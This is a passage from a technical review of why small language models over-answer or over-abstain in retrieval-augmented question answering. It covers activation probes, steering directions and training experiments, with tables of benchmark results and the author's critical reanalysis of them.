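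The two scores moved in opposite directions at 1B and 7B. A change in the answering threshold could produce this pattern if the 1B model became more likely to answer and the 7B model less likely. At 13B and 32B both scores rose, which a threshold change alone would not produce. Those models may have become better at judging the evidence, or only at following a complicated prompt and choosing the right code.

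Subtracting these changes from the DPO scores shows that the effect of size also depends on the stage of tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, refusal accuracy was about 9% at 1B, 5% at 7B and 18% at 32B. After DPO, it rose with every increase in size, so testing only the DPO versions would miss the dip at 7B.

### Models trained to reason

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from.

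| Model | Abstains when it should | Correct when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B, built on Qwen2.5 32B | 43% | 80% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points but lowered abstention by 20 to 28 points. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues made school mathematics problems unanswerable by removing everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and solved the resulting problem.

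The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but then gave a definite answer, so the judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the final reply. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell, depending on the dataset.

Longer reasoning does not have this effect on every model. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, its refusal accuracy stayed within about one point of its original 73%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the AbstentionBench questions where it should have, about as often as Llama 3.1 8B. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that reasoning training rewards definite, confident answers, which agrees with the theory of grading. On that account, the training rewards cause the harm, not reasoning itself.

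There is less evidence for small models. The reinforcement-learning stage lowered the 8B Tülu model's abstention by only 2 points. DeepSeek-R1 7B abstained least often of the four small models that Rajapakse and de Rijke tested, but they did not test the model it was built from.

### A smaller model that abstains more than larger ones

Differences between families can be much larger than differences between sizes. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions, each with two to four research abstracts. For 481 of the questions, the abstracts did not establish the relationship asked about. One such question was how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but its abstracts describe how prolactin affects sodium, so a model that confuses the direction will find plenty of material for an answer.

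In the version of the test shown in the table, the prompt included whether the evidence was sufficient and how to respond. The figures for insufficient evidence therefore measure whether a model will state that the evidence is insufficient when given that information, not whether it can detect this unaided.

| Model | Correctly reports insufficient evidence | Reaches the reference conclusion when studies agree |
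|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 99.4% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.3% | 83.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 52.8% | 85.6% |

Qwen3.5-9B did far better on insufficient evidence than two Gemma models three times its size. It did about as well as they did when the studies agreed, so its higher score did not come from declining everything. The score for insufficient evidence also depends on citations and consistency, but these requirements do not explain the gap. When a judge checked only whether the main conclusion matched the reference, Qwen3.5-9B scored 96.1% and the Gemma models scored 57.6% and 53.0%.

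Further medical training did not make MedGemma, a version of Gemma-3-27B, more likely to report a gap in the evidence. The eight models passed this test 78.3% of the time on average without the hint and 87.9% with it.

Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite error. They tested models on 780 questions where the studies disagreed but human reviewers judged one conclusion better supported, for example because it came from a randomised trial. The prompt told the model to choose a conclusion and explain the choice. Qwen3.5-9B matched the reviewers on only 12.3% of these questions. In 79% of its failures it did not commit to a conclusion, compared with 32% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a stronger model.

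This reluctance does not always decrease with model size, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the reviewers even less often, at 4.1%. Some of it may also be reasonable, because readers can disagree about whether a trial settles a contradiction.

### Why size is hard to isolate

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-27B come from different companies, so differences in training or tuning could explain the gap between them. Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences, but a developer may still train the smaller model on a different amount of text, train it on a larger model's outputs, or tune it separately. Developers also usually train each size only once, so a difference between two sizes may be partly due to chance. The Tülu models come closest to a fair comparison of sizes, but they cover only 8B and 70B.

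Comparing model sizes is also difficult because larger models can more often answer correctly from memory when the documents don't contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* removes this advantage by using invented companies, products and people. It has 54 questions, written in Japanese and translated into English. Each question is asked first with at least eight documents, then again with the useful ones removed. The prompt tells the model to say so when it can't find supporting evidence.

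Even under these conditions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tended to abstain when the evidence was there. AbstentionBench, which includes the same model, found little needless abstention by most models, but its standard prompt doesn't invite them to abstain. The questions in LIT-RAGBench are also demanding, with 42 of the 54 combining two skills, such as following a chain of facts and reading a table with merged cells. A small model may abstain because it can't work out an answer that a more capable reader could. That is still a false abstention, but it comes from weak reading or reasoning, so lowering the answering threshold might only replace the abstentions with wrong answers.

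With 54 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too large to detect a modest effect of model size. Researchers could test this better by training several sizes of model on the same text, tuning them on the same examples and repeating each run. They could then ask each model about invented facts with and without the evidence, under more than one prompt, and report the answer rate in both cases.

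## What internal activations show about the decision to answer

A model may answer that the Tarrow Bridge opened in 1951 even though the passages it was given don't include the year. It may have failed to detect that the year was missing, or detected this and answered anyway. The reply is the same in both cases, so researchers look for a difference in the activations the model computes before it writes its first word.

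### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, that it passes to the next layer. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers, each with 2,560 activations per token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict something about the input, such as whether the passages contain the answer. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the text that activates it. *Steering* means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs.

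The usual way to find a direction for steering is to subtract one average from another:

direction = average activations on unanswerable questions − average activations on answerable questions

new activations = old activations + α × direction

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the reply, though strong enough steering can produce behaviour that would never occur in normal use.

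### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each sparse autoencoder feature:

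separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For "unknown" features, they reversed the subtraction. They kept the features that worked best across all four kinds of name, and these features were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature responds to the real names.

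Ferrando and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned models on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, while strengthening the "known" feature only slightly reduced how often it declined. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These interventions were large, about twice the normal size of the activations. Removing the feature is a better test of what the model ordinarily uses. When they altered Gemma 2 2B's parameters so that no layer could produce the "unknown" direction, the model declined far less often.

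The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, and the base model had no training in declining questions. Gemma's developers later tuned it on examples that encourage declining. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that this tuning reused the base model's existing distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names. On this account, tuning only has to teach a small model to connect unfamiliarity to "I don't know".

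That connection is unreliable. In an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, another feature partly predicted which answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73 (0.5 is chance). This figure covers only questions the model answered, so it answered even when its activations contained some sign that it would be wrong.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude, a much larger model that declines to answer by default. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, signals for a known entity override this default, sometimes wrongly. A familiar name could then trigger an answer even though the model can't recall the fact in question.

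Familiarity is less help with documents, because recognising the Tarrow Bridge's name does not establish whether the passages give the year it opened.

### Signals that evidence is missing

The first strong evidence on documents came from *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which studied models with 11 to 30 billion parameters and trained probes on 800 questions from each of three datasets. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) almost never abstained under a plain prompt, and its replies scored an F1 of 5.7 out of 100 for identifying unanswerable questions. A probe on its last layer scored 86.1, compared with 23.0 for a probe on the raw input, before any layer had combined the words.

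When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the replies scored 85.6, about level with the probe. Slobodkin and colleagues also erased the answerability information from the activations of another model, Flan-UL2. The F1 of its replies on SQuAD 2.0 then fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model had been using at least some of that information.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) extend this to small models in *Knowing Before Answering*. They replaced the names in 2,391 questions and their documents with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory. Each question came with five documents that either contained the answer, lacked it, or gave two contradictory answers. They trained a linear probe on a single layer to tell the three cases apart. The table compares the probe with the best of four prompts that told the model how to respond in each case.

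| Model | Probe accuracy | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 85% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 89% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 50% |

Huq and colleagues report that the smaller models scored about 33%, which is what a model that always answers would score. I doubt that all of this very large gap is real.

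The probe was trained on about 5,000 labelled cases, while the prompted models had none. Replies were limited to 64 tokens, and the scorer detected abstentions by matching set phrases, so it would have missed any that were worded differently. Small models also abstained far more often in GRAB-RAG, which required an "answer or abstain" field.

The probe's own scores are better supported, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 36%. Its task may still have been easier than it sounds. The distractors came from documents for other questions, so a set without the gold passage might contain nothing closely on topic. The contradictory sets contained two nearly identical documents. A probe could therefore do well by detecting relevance and repetition, but those cues would not help with a passage that says when work on the Tarrow Bridge began.

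Tuning hardly changed the probe's accuracy, which was 75% for the base version of OLMo-2-1B, 77% after supervised fine-tuning and 78% for the finished model. Kirichenko and colleagues found that tuning recipes can change abstention by much more than this, so the recipes probably differ mainly in how they affect the model's use of the information the probe detects.

### Whether the signals transfer to new data

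A probe can learn quirks of its training set. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) tested this on four datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, which contains deliberately tempting wrong answers. For Llama 3 8B, an ordinary probe caught 87% of unanswerable questions from the dataset it was trained on, while a single direction, calculated by subtracting average activations, caught 83.6%. In results that also cover a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the detection rate on unfamiliar datasets dropped by an average of 30.2% for the probe and 7.4% for the direction.

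The direction still worked best with a new cut-off for each dataset, and setting one requires some labelled questions from the new source. Lavi and colleagues checked 100 of its apparent errors by hand and found that the label was wrong in 26 of them.

Other methods have had similar trouble. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) finds features in Gemma 2 that track answerability across datasets, but the standard feature search misses them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes that the performance of HalluRAG, an earlier set of classifiers built for RAG, drops sharply across datasets.

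Companies have begun to use activations to decide which answers to show. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the bank Capital One in which a small network, trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations over the words of a finished answer, estimates whether the answer is correct. The system hides answers with low estimates and showed customer-support staff the other 70.1%, with a precision of 0.95. Activations from the middle layer alone worked about as well as those from the last layer and took less time.

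The training labels came from experts who reviewed answers from the same support system, so another organisation cannot assume the same precision on its own documents. Huang and colleagues also treat the search results as correct. Their estimate covers any wrong answer, including a misreading of a good passage, so it does not separately measure over-answering after a failed search.

### Copying from documents and recalling from memory

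Activations can also help trace where a wrong answer came from. In Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, the main subject is Llama 2 7B. Two kinds of component matter here. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them mostly copy. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time and supply much of what the model recalls from training. Sun and colleagues score both for each word of a reply:

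context score = similarity between the new word and the passage words that a head weights most heavily

memory score = how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's predictions for the next word

The study compared faithful replies with replies that human annotators had marked as hallucinated. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in the faithful replies. The later feed-forward layers had higher memory scores in the hallucinated ones. In a causal test, adding noise to the copying heads and amplifying those feed-forward layers each affected the probability of faithful replies more than doing the same to other components. A detector that combines the two scores reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

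Sun and colleagues study cases in which the retrieved text is accurate and relevant, so their account best fits a model that overrides a good passage with something from memory. Distractors often cause the opposite error, in which the model follows a bad passage. In the deleted-article test, for example, most of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. Such an answer could get a high context score and pass as faithful. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) likewise links errors to shallow processing dominated by the context, and correct answers to processing more closely constrained by the question.

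### What steering changes

Lavi and colleagues steered their two models along the unanswerability direction. At α = 2, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At α = −2, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction clearly affects whether the models answer. However, at α = 2 the models barely distinguished the two kinds of question (d′ of about 0.2), so adding the direction worked by raising the threshold for answering.

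The direction may not be specific to missing evidence either. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, unfamiliar names and harmful requests. They used pairs of questions that differed only in the crucial phrase, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. Steering with any one direction affected abstention for the other two reasons, and adding a direction also made the model abstain needlessly more often.

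*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* reports that an activation direction taken from question-answering data also raised abstention on conversational openers, from 8–14% to 64–90%. A Llama model greeted with "Hey man, what's up?" replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. This again suggests that the direction controls a general tendency to withhold a reply, for which missing evidence is only one possible trigger.

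### Failure to detect or failure to act

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compare the information in a model's activations with the decision it makes. They tested ten instruction-tuned models, seven of them under 10 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, on MuSiQue questions with a supporting document removed, and on questions that have no definite answer. Before writing anything, a model scores every possible next token. From these scores they calculate:

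margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model is more likely to answer than abstain, and the margin's sign matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also abstained on 32% of the answerable questions.

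To find the components responsible for the decision to answer, Nguyen and colleagues assigned a trainable value to each attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained these values to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while a second objective pushed all the values up in one run and down in another. A median of 5.2% of components had values that resisted this push. Among these, the components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the later correction is often too weak.

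The interventions only partly support the idea that some components push towards an answer and others act late to hold it back. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised false abstentions by a similar amount, from 32.0% to 41.5%. Disabling the components that favour answering made the models answer *more* often and lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.17, so those components must also carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable.

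Reading the components separately gave a more useful result. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' individual contributions to the margin and used it to decide whether to answer. The table shows how often each decision was right for the seven small models.

| Model | Model's own margin | Classifier on its components |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.3% | 75.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 71.4% | 81.5% |
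| Phi-4-mini | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.7% | 85.5% |

On average, wrong decisions fell from 33% to about 20%. The small models could therefore have avoided roughly 40% of their errors using information they had already computed, which is good evidence that they failed to act on it. Unlike steering, the classifier improved the separation of answerable from unanswerable questions. Across all ten models, it reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also beat the margin for every model tested on two datasets it had not been trained on, though by a smaller average of 6.9 percentage points. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so some of its advantage may come from learning what each dataset counts as unanswerable.

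Poor detection remains a likely cause of many of the other errors, though some may reflect bad labels or information that the classifier could not extract. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was also high when it had only two of the three paragraphs a question needed, which suggests that small models have difficulty telling partial evidence from complete evidence. Poor detection probably matters more when the evidence is almost sufficient, and failure to act on what the model detects probably matters more when the answer is plainly absent.

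A model's written reasoning can also show a failure to act on recognised gaps in information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures how often reasoning models recognise that a question lacks necessary information and how often they then abstain. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised both rates, but the models still answered some questions after recognising the gap.

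## Training experiments that teach small models to abstain

Comparing released models can't establish why they over-answer, because they differ in too many ways. In a training experiment, researchers train copies of one model on different examples or rewards, then give every copy the same test. If training causes over-answering, a copy trained only on answers should stop abstaining, and a copy rewarded for abstaining should abstain more. Either result would show that training affects how often a model answers. Showing that training improves a model's judgment of the evidence is harder, because a copy must gain correct abstentions without losing a similar share of legitimate answers.

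### Training on the point where evidence becomes sufficient

Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,400 questions, each with four versions of the supplied text: unhelpful, partial, just sufficient and more than sufficient. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The texts had at most 1,400 characters, far shorter than what a search usually returns.

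The score s for each version is the log probability of the start of the correct answer minus that of the abstention marker, as in their flip-accuracy measure. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses. In the formulas, m is a margin that can differ between terms, and δ is a small allowance.

- *Level*: the ordinary loss for producing the marker on versions 1 and 2 and the answer on versions 3 and 4.
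- *Pre-boundary*: max(0, s + m) on versions 1 and 2, which reaches zero only when the score falls to −m or lower.
- *Flip*: max(0, s₂ + m) + max(0, m − s₃), which pushes apart the scores on either side of the point where the evidence becomes sufficient.
- *Stability*: max(0, s₃ − s₄ − δ), which penalises a drop in the score when the text gains extra support.
- *Recall*: max(0, m − s) on ordinary answerable questions, to limit false abstention.

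Suppose m is 1, and the model scores −0.4 on the partial text and 0.3 on the sufficient one. It already favours the right response to both, but the flip loss is still 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, so training continues to push the two scores apart.

Sato and colleagues compared this method with three others, using the same training questions. They trained one copy of the model on only the sufficient texts and their answers. They trained another with a token-level method adapted from SEAL, which trains a rejection token and uses its probability to steer the wording of the reply. For the third, they used a version of R-Tuning, which teaches a model to state whether it is sure or unsure.

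| Training | Abstains before evidence suffices | Favours the answer once it suffices | Flip accuracy | False abstention, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Evidence boundary | 93.4% | 83.3% | 0.807 | 23.4% |
| Token-level | 92.5% | 93.0% | 0.781 | 23.6% |
| R-Tuning style | 90.4% | 57.0% | 0.412 | 24.7% |

The copy trained only on answers never abstained, as the theory predicts. But the comparison does not include the model before this training, so it can't show how much abstention the training removed. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes that baseline. Before tuning, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 36% of factual questions when given ten irrelevant passages. After tuning on examples whose target was always the correct answer, it abstained on none.

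Boundary training beat the token-level method by only 2.6 percentage points on flip accuracy, in a single training run. On a test of 500 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two such scores would be about five points. The token-level method more often favours the answer too early, while boundary training more often fails to answer once the evidence is sufficient. The model favoured the answer too early on about 15% of questions with the token-level method and 3% with boundary training, calculated by subtracting flip accuracy from the share of sufficient texts on which the model favours the answer. Comparing answer rates before and after the evidence is sufficient gives a d′ of roughly 2.5 for boundary training and 2.9 for the token-level method. By that measure, the extra loss terms made the model more reluctant to answer without making it better at judging evidence.

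On ordinary answerable questions, boundary training lowered exact match to 45.9%, from 54.6% for the answer-only copy. This drop of about nine points is much smaller than the 23% false-abstention rate, so many of the false abstentions probably replaced answers that would have been wrong.

On held-out unanswerable questions, unsupported answers made up 9.5% of replies after boundary training, 10.1% with the token-level method and 77.8% after answer-only training. The last figure should be near 100% for a copy that never abstains, but the automatic judge may have accepted some answers as supported, or some questions may have been answerable after all. The questions came from the same three datasets as the training examples, so these results are weak evidence of transfer. The boundary-trained model did worst on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with 18.0% unsupported answers, compared with 5.6% on HotpotQA.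 Sato and colleagues attribute this to texts that contain the right names but lack the fact connecting them.

### A reward for abstaining correctly

Rajapakse and de Rijke trained Llama 3.2 3B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that makes well-rewarded replies more likely while limiting the size of each change. The reward for a reply is:

reward = relevance + 0.8 × quality + correctness + format

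- *Relevance* is a ranking model's score for how relevant the written reasoning is to the question, minus its score for the most relevant single document. It is positive only if the reasoning beats every document.
- *Quality* is another model's rating of fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- *Correctness* is +φ if the tagged answer matches the reference and −φ otherwise. The value of φ rises from 3 to 7 between training steps 100 and 800. When the gold documents are missing, the only correct answer is "NO-RES".
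- *Format* is +1 if the reply uses the required tags and −1 if it doesn't.

A further penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original word probabilities, and a reply that never properly ends loses 2 points.

The correctness term can reward a model that reads poorly for abstaining even when the documents probably contain the answer. Late in training, "NO-RES" loses 7 points if the gold passage about the Tarrow Bridge is present, the same as a wrong year. The model therefore scores highest on this term by abstaining whenever the documents are more likely to lack the answer than the model is to answer correctly. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the documents contain the answer, but the model reads such documents correctly only half the time. Answering is then right 30% of the time and abstaining 40%, so abstaining scores higher on average.

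Rajapakse and de Rijke also trained a copy without the relevance term. The table gives averages over their four question sets.

| | Original | Without relevance term | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention, distractors only | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| False abstention, gold passages only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| False abstention, gold plus distractors | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy, gold passages only | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
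| Accuracy, gold plus distractors | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |

With distractors present, accuracy rose by 13.5 points, a relative increase of 34%. The paper's abstract gives 39.8%, which does not match the increase calculated from these averages.

False abstention on gold passages nearly tripled, yet accuracy on them rose by 11 points because wrong or unusable outputs fell from 47% to 17%. Some of that improvement is surely due to formatting, since the scoring counts an untagged answer as a failure and training rewards the use of tags.

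StrategyQA again distorts the averages. With distractors, the fully trained model has a false-abstention rate of 86% and an accuracy of 35% on that dataset. A reply can't be both an abstention and a correct answer, and the two rates add up to more than 100%, so they cannot describe the same set of outputs. Without StrategyQA, false abstention on gold passages rose from 10% to 19%.

Rajapakse and de Rijke do not report d′, but their tables allow an estimate if every output other than an abstention counts as an answer. On BioASQ, comparing gold passages with distractors alone gives:

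- Original: z(87.7%) − z(51.7%) = 1.16 − 0.04 = 1.1
- Without the relevance term: z(72.6%) − z(16.6%) = 0.60 + 0.97 = 1.6
- Full method: z(82.0%) − z(30.1%) = 0.92 + 0.52 = 1.4

A fairer comparison uses gold passages mixed with distractors, because then both kinds of input contain distractors.

| Estimated d′, gold plus distractors against distractors alone | BioASQ | PubMedQA | BeerQA |
|---|---|---|---|
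| Original | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Without relevance term | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Full method | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Training used only BeerQA, so the two biomedical sets test transfer. The gain is large on PubMedQA and small on BioASQ, where formatting could account for most of it. If a fifth of the original model's failures to abstain on BioASQ were actually abstentions without tags, its d′ there would have been about 1.4. The same correction on BeerQA would raise the original model's d′ only to just under 2.0, well short of the trained model's 2.7. Training therefore probably improved discrimination and also made the model more reluctant to answer.

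Adding the relevance term mainly made the model less reluctant to answer. With distractors on BioASQ, it cut false abstention from 30% to 15%, but it also cut correct abstention from 83% to 70%, and d′ hardly changed. The term may reward any answer, true or not, because a made-up sentence about when the Tarrow Bridge opened is as relevant to the question as a true one.

### Tuning on what the model cannot recall

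R-Tuning, introduced in 2023, uses simpler labels. Researchers ask a model questions without documents, find the ones it gets wrong, and train it to reply "I don't know" to those. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that such labels work when they match what the model doesn't know. But the labels depend only on what the model remembers, while a model in a RAG system also receives retrieved passages.

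Zhou and colleagues tested R-Tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried in-context tuning, in which the training examples include passages. In one version, every passage was irrelevant, and the model was trained to give the answer if it could recall it and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The table compares questions the model could usually answer closed-book (recalled) with those it couldn't (unrecalled). The rates for unrecalled questions and the correct-answer rates are calculated from other figures in the paper, which are consistent with a test of 152 recalled and 148 unrecalled questions.

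| Qwen2.5-7B | Abstains with ten irrelevant passages, recalled questions | Abstains with ten irrelevant passages, unrecalled questions | d′ | Correct with one good passage and nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36% | 37% | 0.0 | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 68% | 76% | 0.2 | 79% |
| In-context tuning, irrelevant passages | 27% | 58% | 0.8 | 64% |

Zhou and colleagues let the model combine memory with documents, so they count abstention as an error when the model can answer the question from memory. If the rules allowed only the documents, every abstention with ten irrelevant passages would be correct, and R-Tuning would look successful.

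By their standard, R-Tuning did little except make the model abstain more. It also damaged the model's knowledge. Without passages, the share of recalled questions it answered wrongly rose from 22% to 34%.

In-context tuning taught the model to separate what it could recall from what it couldn't, but made it worse at answering questions when it had a good passage. The untrained model always answered those questions, while the tuned one abstained on 23% of them, and its correct answers fell by 22 points. Since every passage in its training had been useless, the model seems to have learned to ignore passages in general.

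In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoid this by labelling each training question according to both sources. They test the model's memory by sampling closed-book answers and use GPT-4o to check the passages. They then build pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model recalls the answer | Prefer the answer, reject "I don't know" | Prefer the answer, reject "I don't know" and errors drawn from the passages |
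| Model does not recall it | Prefer the answer, reject "I don't know" and wrong answers | Prefer "I don't know", reject wrong answers and even the correct one |

In the bottom-right cell, a correct but unsupported answer ranks below abstaining. This is unusually strict and matches the definition of over-answering. Training on 10,000 such pairs combines direct preference optimisation, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies, and a small classifier that predicts the cell.

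The experiment started with a Llama 2 7B model that earlier researchers had trained to answer despite noisy passages, and which never abstained. After the new training, it abstained on 65.0% of questions that neither source could answer. The share of other questions it answered correctly fell from 70.2% to 63.7%, and the published precision implies that it wrongly abstained on about 21% of them. Removing the bottom-right examples from training returned abstention to zero, so learning which answers were wrong was not enough to teach the model to abstain.

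This training improved discrimination too. The abstention rates give a d′ of about 1.2 after training, compared with only about 0.6 for a cut-off based on the consistency of the same starting model's repeated answers. For a Llama 3 8B model that already abstained occasionally, d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.4, and its correct answers increased from 60.9% to 64.5%.

The Llama 2 model's correct answers fell to 49.4% when Sun and colleagues labelled questions by the passages alone, and to 32.6% when they used the model's memory alone, as in R-Tuning. The scoring lets the model use both sources, so it favours labels based on both. The test questions also come from the same three datasets as the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training transfers to other datasets.

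### Rewarding the decision separately from the answer

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, train a model to declare whether the evidence suffices before it answers. If it does, the model quotes the supporting sentences. If it doesn't, the model says so and may still offer a guess from memory. A reply earns points in stages:

- an invalid format earns 0;
- a valid format with the wrong decision about the evidence earns 0.5;
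- correctly reporting insufficient evidence earns 1.5;
- correctly reporting sufficient evidence earns 1.5, plus a score for how closely the quotation and the answer match the references.

This reward gives a weak reader no reason to abstain on good evidence, whereas Rajapakse and de Rijke's correctness term does. A model that recognises the gold passage but misreads it still earns at least 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for abstaining.

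The examples come from several search methods, so the distractors vary in how closely they resemble an answer. Half the examples have their supporting passages removed. Zhao and colleagues used the same passages to test other training methods on the same base model, Qwen3-4B.

| Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA | Correct when evidence is present | Abstains when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89.5% | 60.8% |
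| TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |

TrustAlign trains models on preferences for well-supported answers and refusals, while ARENA's reward, much like Search-R1's, doesn't account for missing evidence. The same small model can learn to answer far too often or refuse far too often, depending on its training, which is evidence against the idea that size determines the behaviour.

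GRACE's gain over the untrained model on this set is small, and with 204 unanswerable questions and one training run, a five-point difference could be chance. The result on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, is much stronger. Abstention rose from 42.2% to 74.9%, while correct answers fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. A reply counts as an abstention if it reports insufficient evidence, even if a guess follows, so some of these replies would fail a test that required the model to decline outright.

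The same reward had a different effect on Llama 3.1 8B. On HotpotQA, the untrained model abstained heavily, declining 89.2% of unanswerable questions and correctly answering only 27.4% of answerable ones. GRACE raised correct answers to 88.9% but halved correct abstention to 44.6%. On QASPER, by contrast, it raised abstention from 30.7% to 74.5% with almost no change in correct answers. The prompts also differed, with three worked examples for the untrained models and none for the GRACE models.

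### Very small models built to read documents

Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026), in *OCC-RAG*, trained base versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on about 3.25 million synthetic examples of answering from supplied passages. Only 43,000 of these, or 1.3%, call for abstention. Every example includes written reasoning that analyses the question and the sources, followed by the label "answerable" or "unanswerable" and then the final answer. This order lets the reasoning inform the decision, which GRAB-RAG's output format did not allow.

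Unanswerable examples were created by removing some of the gold passages and having a separate reading model try the question. If the reading model failed to find the original answer, the example was labelled unanswerable. But the reading model could also fail when the remaining evidence was sufficient but difficult, and training on that label would teach a model to abstain when it had enough evidence to answer.

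The table gives results for MuSiQue, with ten passages per question. Figures in brackets are for Qwen3's reasoning mode.

| Model | Abstains when evidence is missing | Correct when evidence is present |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.3% (70.0%) | 13.2% (17.2%) |
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 86.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.7% (82.8%) | 20.1% (30.7%) |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 87.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.8% | 30.1% |
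| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% (90.3%) | 39.3% (43.9%) |

A model with 0.6 billion parameters can evidently learn to abstain nearly as often as one with 8 billion. Qwen3-0.6B's abstention rate rose from 6.3% to 86.9% after training, but switching on reasoning without training raised it to 70.0%. A fairer estimate of the gain from training is therefore about 17 points.

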